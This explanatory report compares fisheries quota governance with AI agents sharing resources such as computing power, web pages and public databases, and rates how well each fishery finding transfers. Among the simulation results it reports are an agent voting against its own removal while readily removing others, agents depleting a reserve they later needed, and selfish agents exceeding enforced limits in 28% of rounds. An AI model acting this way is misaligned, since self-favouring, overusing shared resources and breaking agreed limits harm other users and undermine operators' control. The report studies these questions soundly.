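Economists expect quota owners to protect a fish stock because the quota's price depends on future catches. Suppose a lower catch limit would cost a quota owner 40 cents now but add 30 cents to the owner's income in every later year. At an interest rate of 10%, the later gains are worth $3 today, so the owner should support the lower limit. But if there is a 50% chance each year that the government will cancel the quota, the later gains are worth only 25 cents, and the owner should oppose it.

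Grainger and Costello (2011), in *The Value of Secure Property Rights*, studied the security of fishing rights by comparing a quota's yearly return with its price. If a quota earns $2 a year, a price of $20 suggests much more confidence in the right than a price of $8. Newell and colleagues report that New Zealand's quota prices fit this kind of reasoning, but there is less evidence that owners with secure rights take better care of the fish. *Individual Transferable Quota contribution to environmental stewardship*, by van Putten, Boschetti and colleagues, calls that link "a theory in need of validation" in its subtitle.

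An agent would have the same incentive only if it lasted until the benefits arrived, received them and took them into account. Some agents already run for long periods and can spend money. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues mention, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, but the money still belongs to the cardholder.

Agents can act as if they had something to lose. In Rehm's game, Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent, but 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen. But an operator can alter such preferences by changing the prompt. The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* ran down a reserve that they would need later, so a future benefit doesn't guarantee restraint.

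The operator has to hold the financial stake and write instructions for the agent that reflect it. Unlike a New Zealand quota owner who leased fishing rights to a skipper, an operator can read the agent's log and correct its instructions.

Few operators now hold anything like a fishing quota. Copilot's credits last a month and providers forbid resale, so there is no quota price that could rise when users consume less. AI companies benefit if people continue to publish openly, but when one company limits its crawlers, competitors that don't limit theirs benefit too. Operators would have a stake like a quota owner's only if the resource's owner sold them lasting, transferable shares of its capacity. Even then, restraint would add little to the value of a share in computing power, because computing power doesn't grow back faster when people use less of it.

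### Could owners or better training solve the problem?

Much of fisheries governance exists because nobody can count the fish or watch every boat. When one organisation controls both a software resource and access to it, it can measure use and refuse the next request, so it probably has little need for quotas, user meetings or patrols. It still has to choose a sensible limit, measure the right thing and recognise users who open several accounts.

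Training may also achieve more than institutions do. Huang and colleagues argue that no contract can cover every situation, so agents need to care about one another's results. In their model, an agent maximises its own gain plus λ times the group's total gain, where λ is zero for a selfish agent. In the earlier GovSim example, an agent that took an extra ton gained 0.6 tons over two months but reduced the whole group's total by 1 ton. An agent with λ above 0.6 would not take the extra ton. The researchers estimated λ from five models' choices in simpler games, and the estimates were close to zero for all except GPT-4o.

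They also tested a two-player game in which a contract could require cooperation but couldn't detect effort. The table shows how much of the best possible result the players achieved, averaged over the five models.

| Contract | Told to be selfish | No added aim | Told to favour the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

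Agents told to favour the group did almost perfectly with or without a contract. In the fishing game, the most cooperative groups caught about 120 units more in total than the most selfish groups, a difference nearly four times the gain from an unenforced contract. Even when a program enforced the contract, selfish agents tried to exceed their limits in 28% of rounds.

The results in the middle column are more favourable to institutions. Agents given no added aim went from 9% to almost 90% of the best result once they could make a contract. Huang and colleagues also used prompts to make agents cooperative, so they did not test whether training would reliably make them cooperate. They acknowledge that a single selfish agent can still cause a collapse.

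Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, replies that a platform open to everyone can't assume all its agents have cooperative instructions. He describes a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation was scored from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Without any institution, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the only model that sometimes cooperated died out. With contracts, mediation or repeated play, the scores rose above 0.99.

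Many shared resources have no single owner who could impose such arrangements. A website's owner controls its pages but not the supply of open pages across the web, and several companies may give agents access to the same public database. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments, no central body can make every agent identify itself or shut it down.

The lack of an owner is also a problem for Tewolde's remedies, because the contracts in his games relied on software to make the agreed payments. Agents on the open web would first need an authority that their operators accept, or control over access, as the Pacific tuna states had. Cooperative training would still help in the meantime, but operators who used it could lose out to those who did not.

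### How well each finding transfers

The ratings in the last column depend on whether the cause of each fishery result is also present among agents, and on any direct evidence.

| Fishery finding | Strength of fishery evidence | Evidence on agents | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure shares slow the race to fish | Strong | No direct test | Probably well, for a fixed pool that users rush to use |
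| Shares protect a stock only if the total limit is sound and enforced | Moderate | Personal limits helped in one simulation, but agents often set caps badly in another | Well for the need for a sound limit, unknown for shares |
| Quota owners protect the stock because their quota gains value | Weak to moderate | Operators could hold such a stake, but few do | Poorly at present |
| Users under-report their catch when nobody checks | Strong, though the amount is disputed | No direct test, but dishonesty in markets | Probably well without metering, irrelevant with it |
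| High success rates can hide a shrinking stock | Strong for cod | No direct test | Possibly well for open web pages, poorly for metered computing |
| Published closures can attract users | Strong, but from one fishery | No direct test | Uncertain |
| Self-made rules need exclusion and outside support | Moderate, mostly from case studies | Supported by several simulations with selfish or dishonest agents | Well, if the outside authority is honest |
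| Separate authorities together allow too much use | Strong for mackerel, with few other cases | No direct test | Probably well where nobody controls total access |
| Limits on effort weaken as users become more efficient | Moderate | Supported by GitHub's change from counting requests to counting tokens | Very well |
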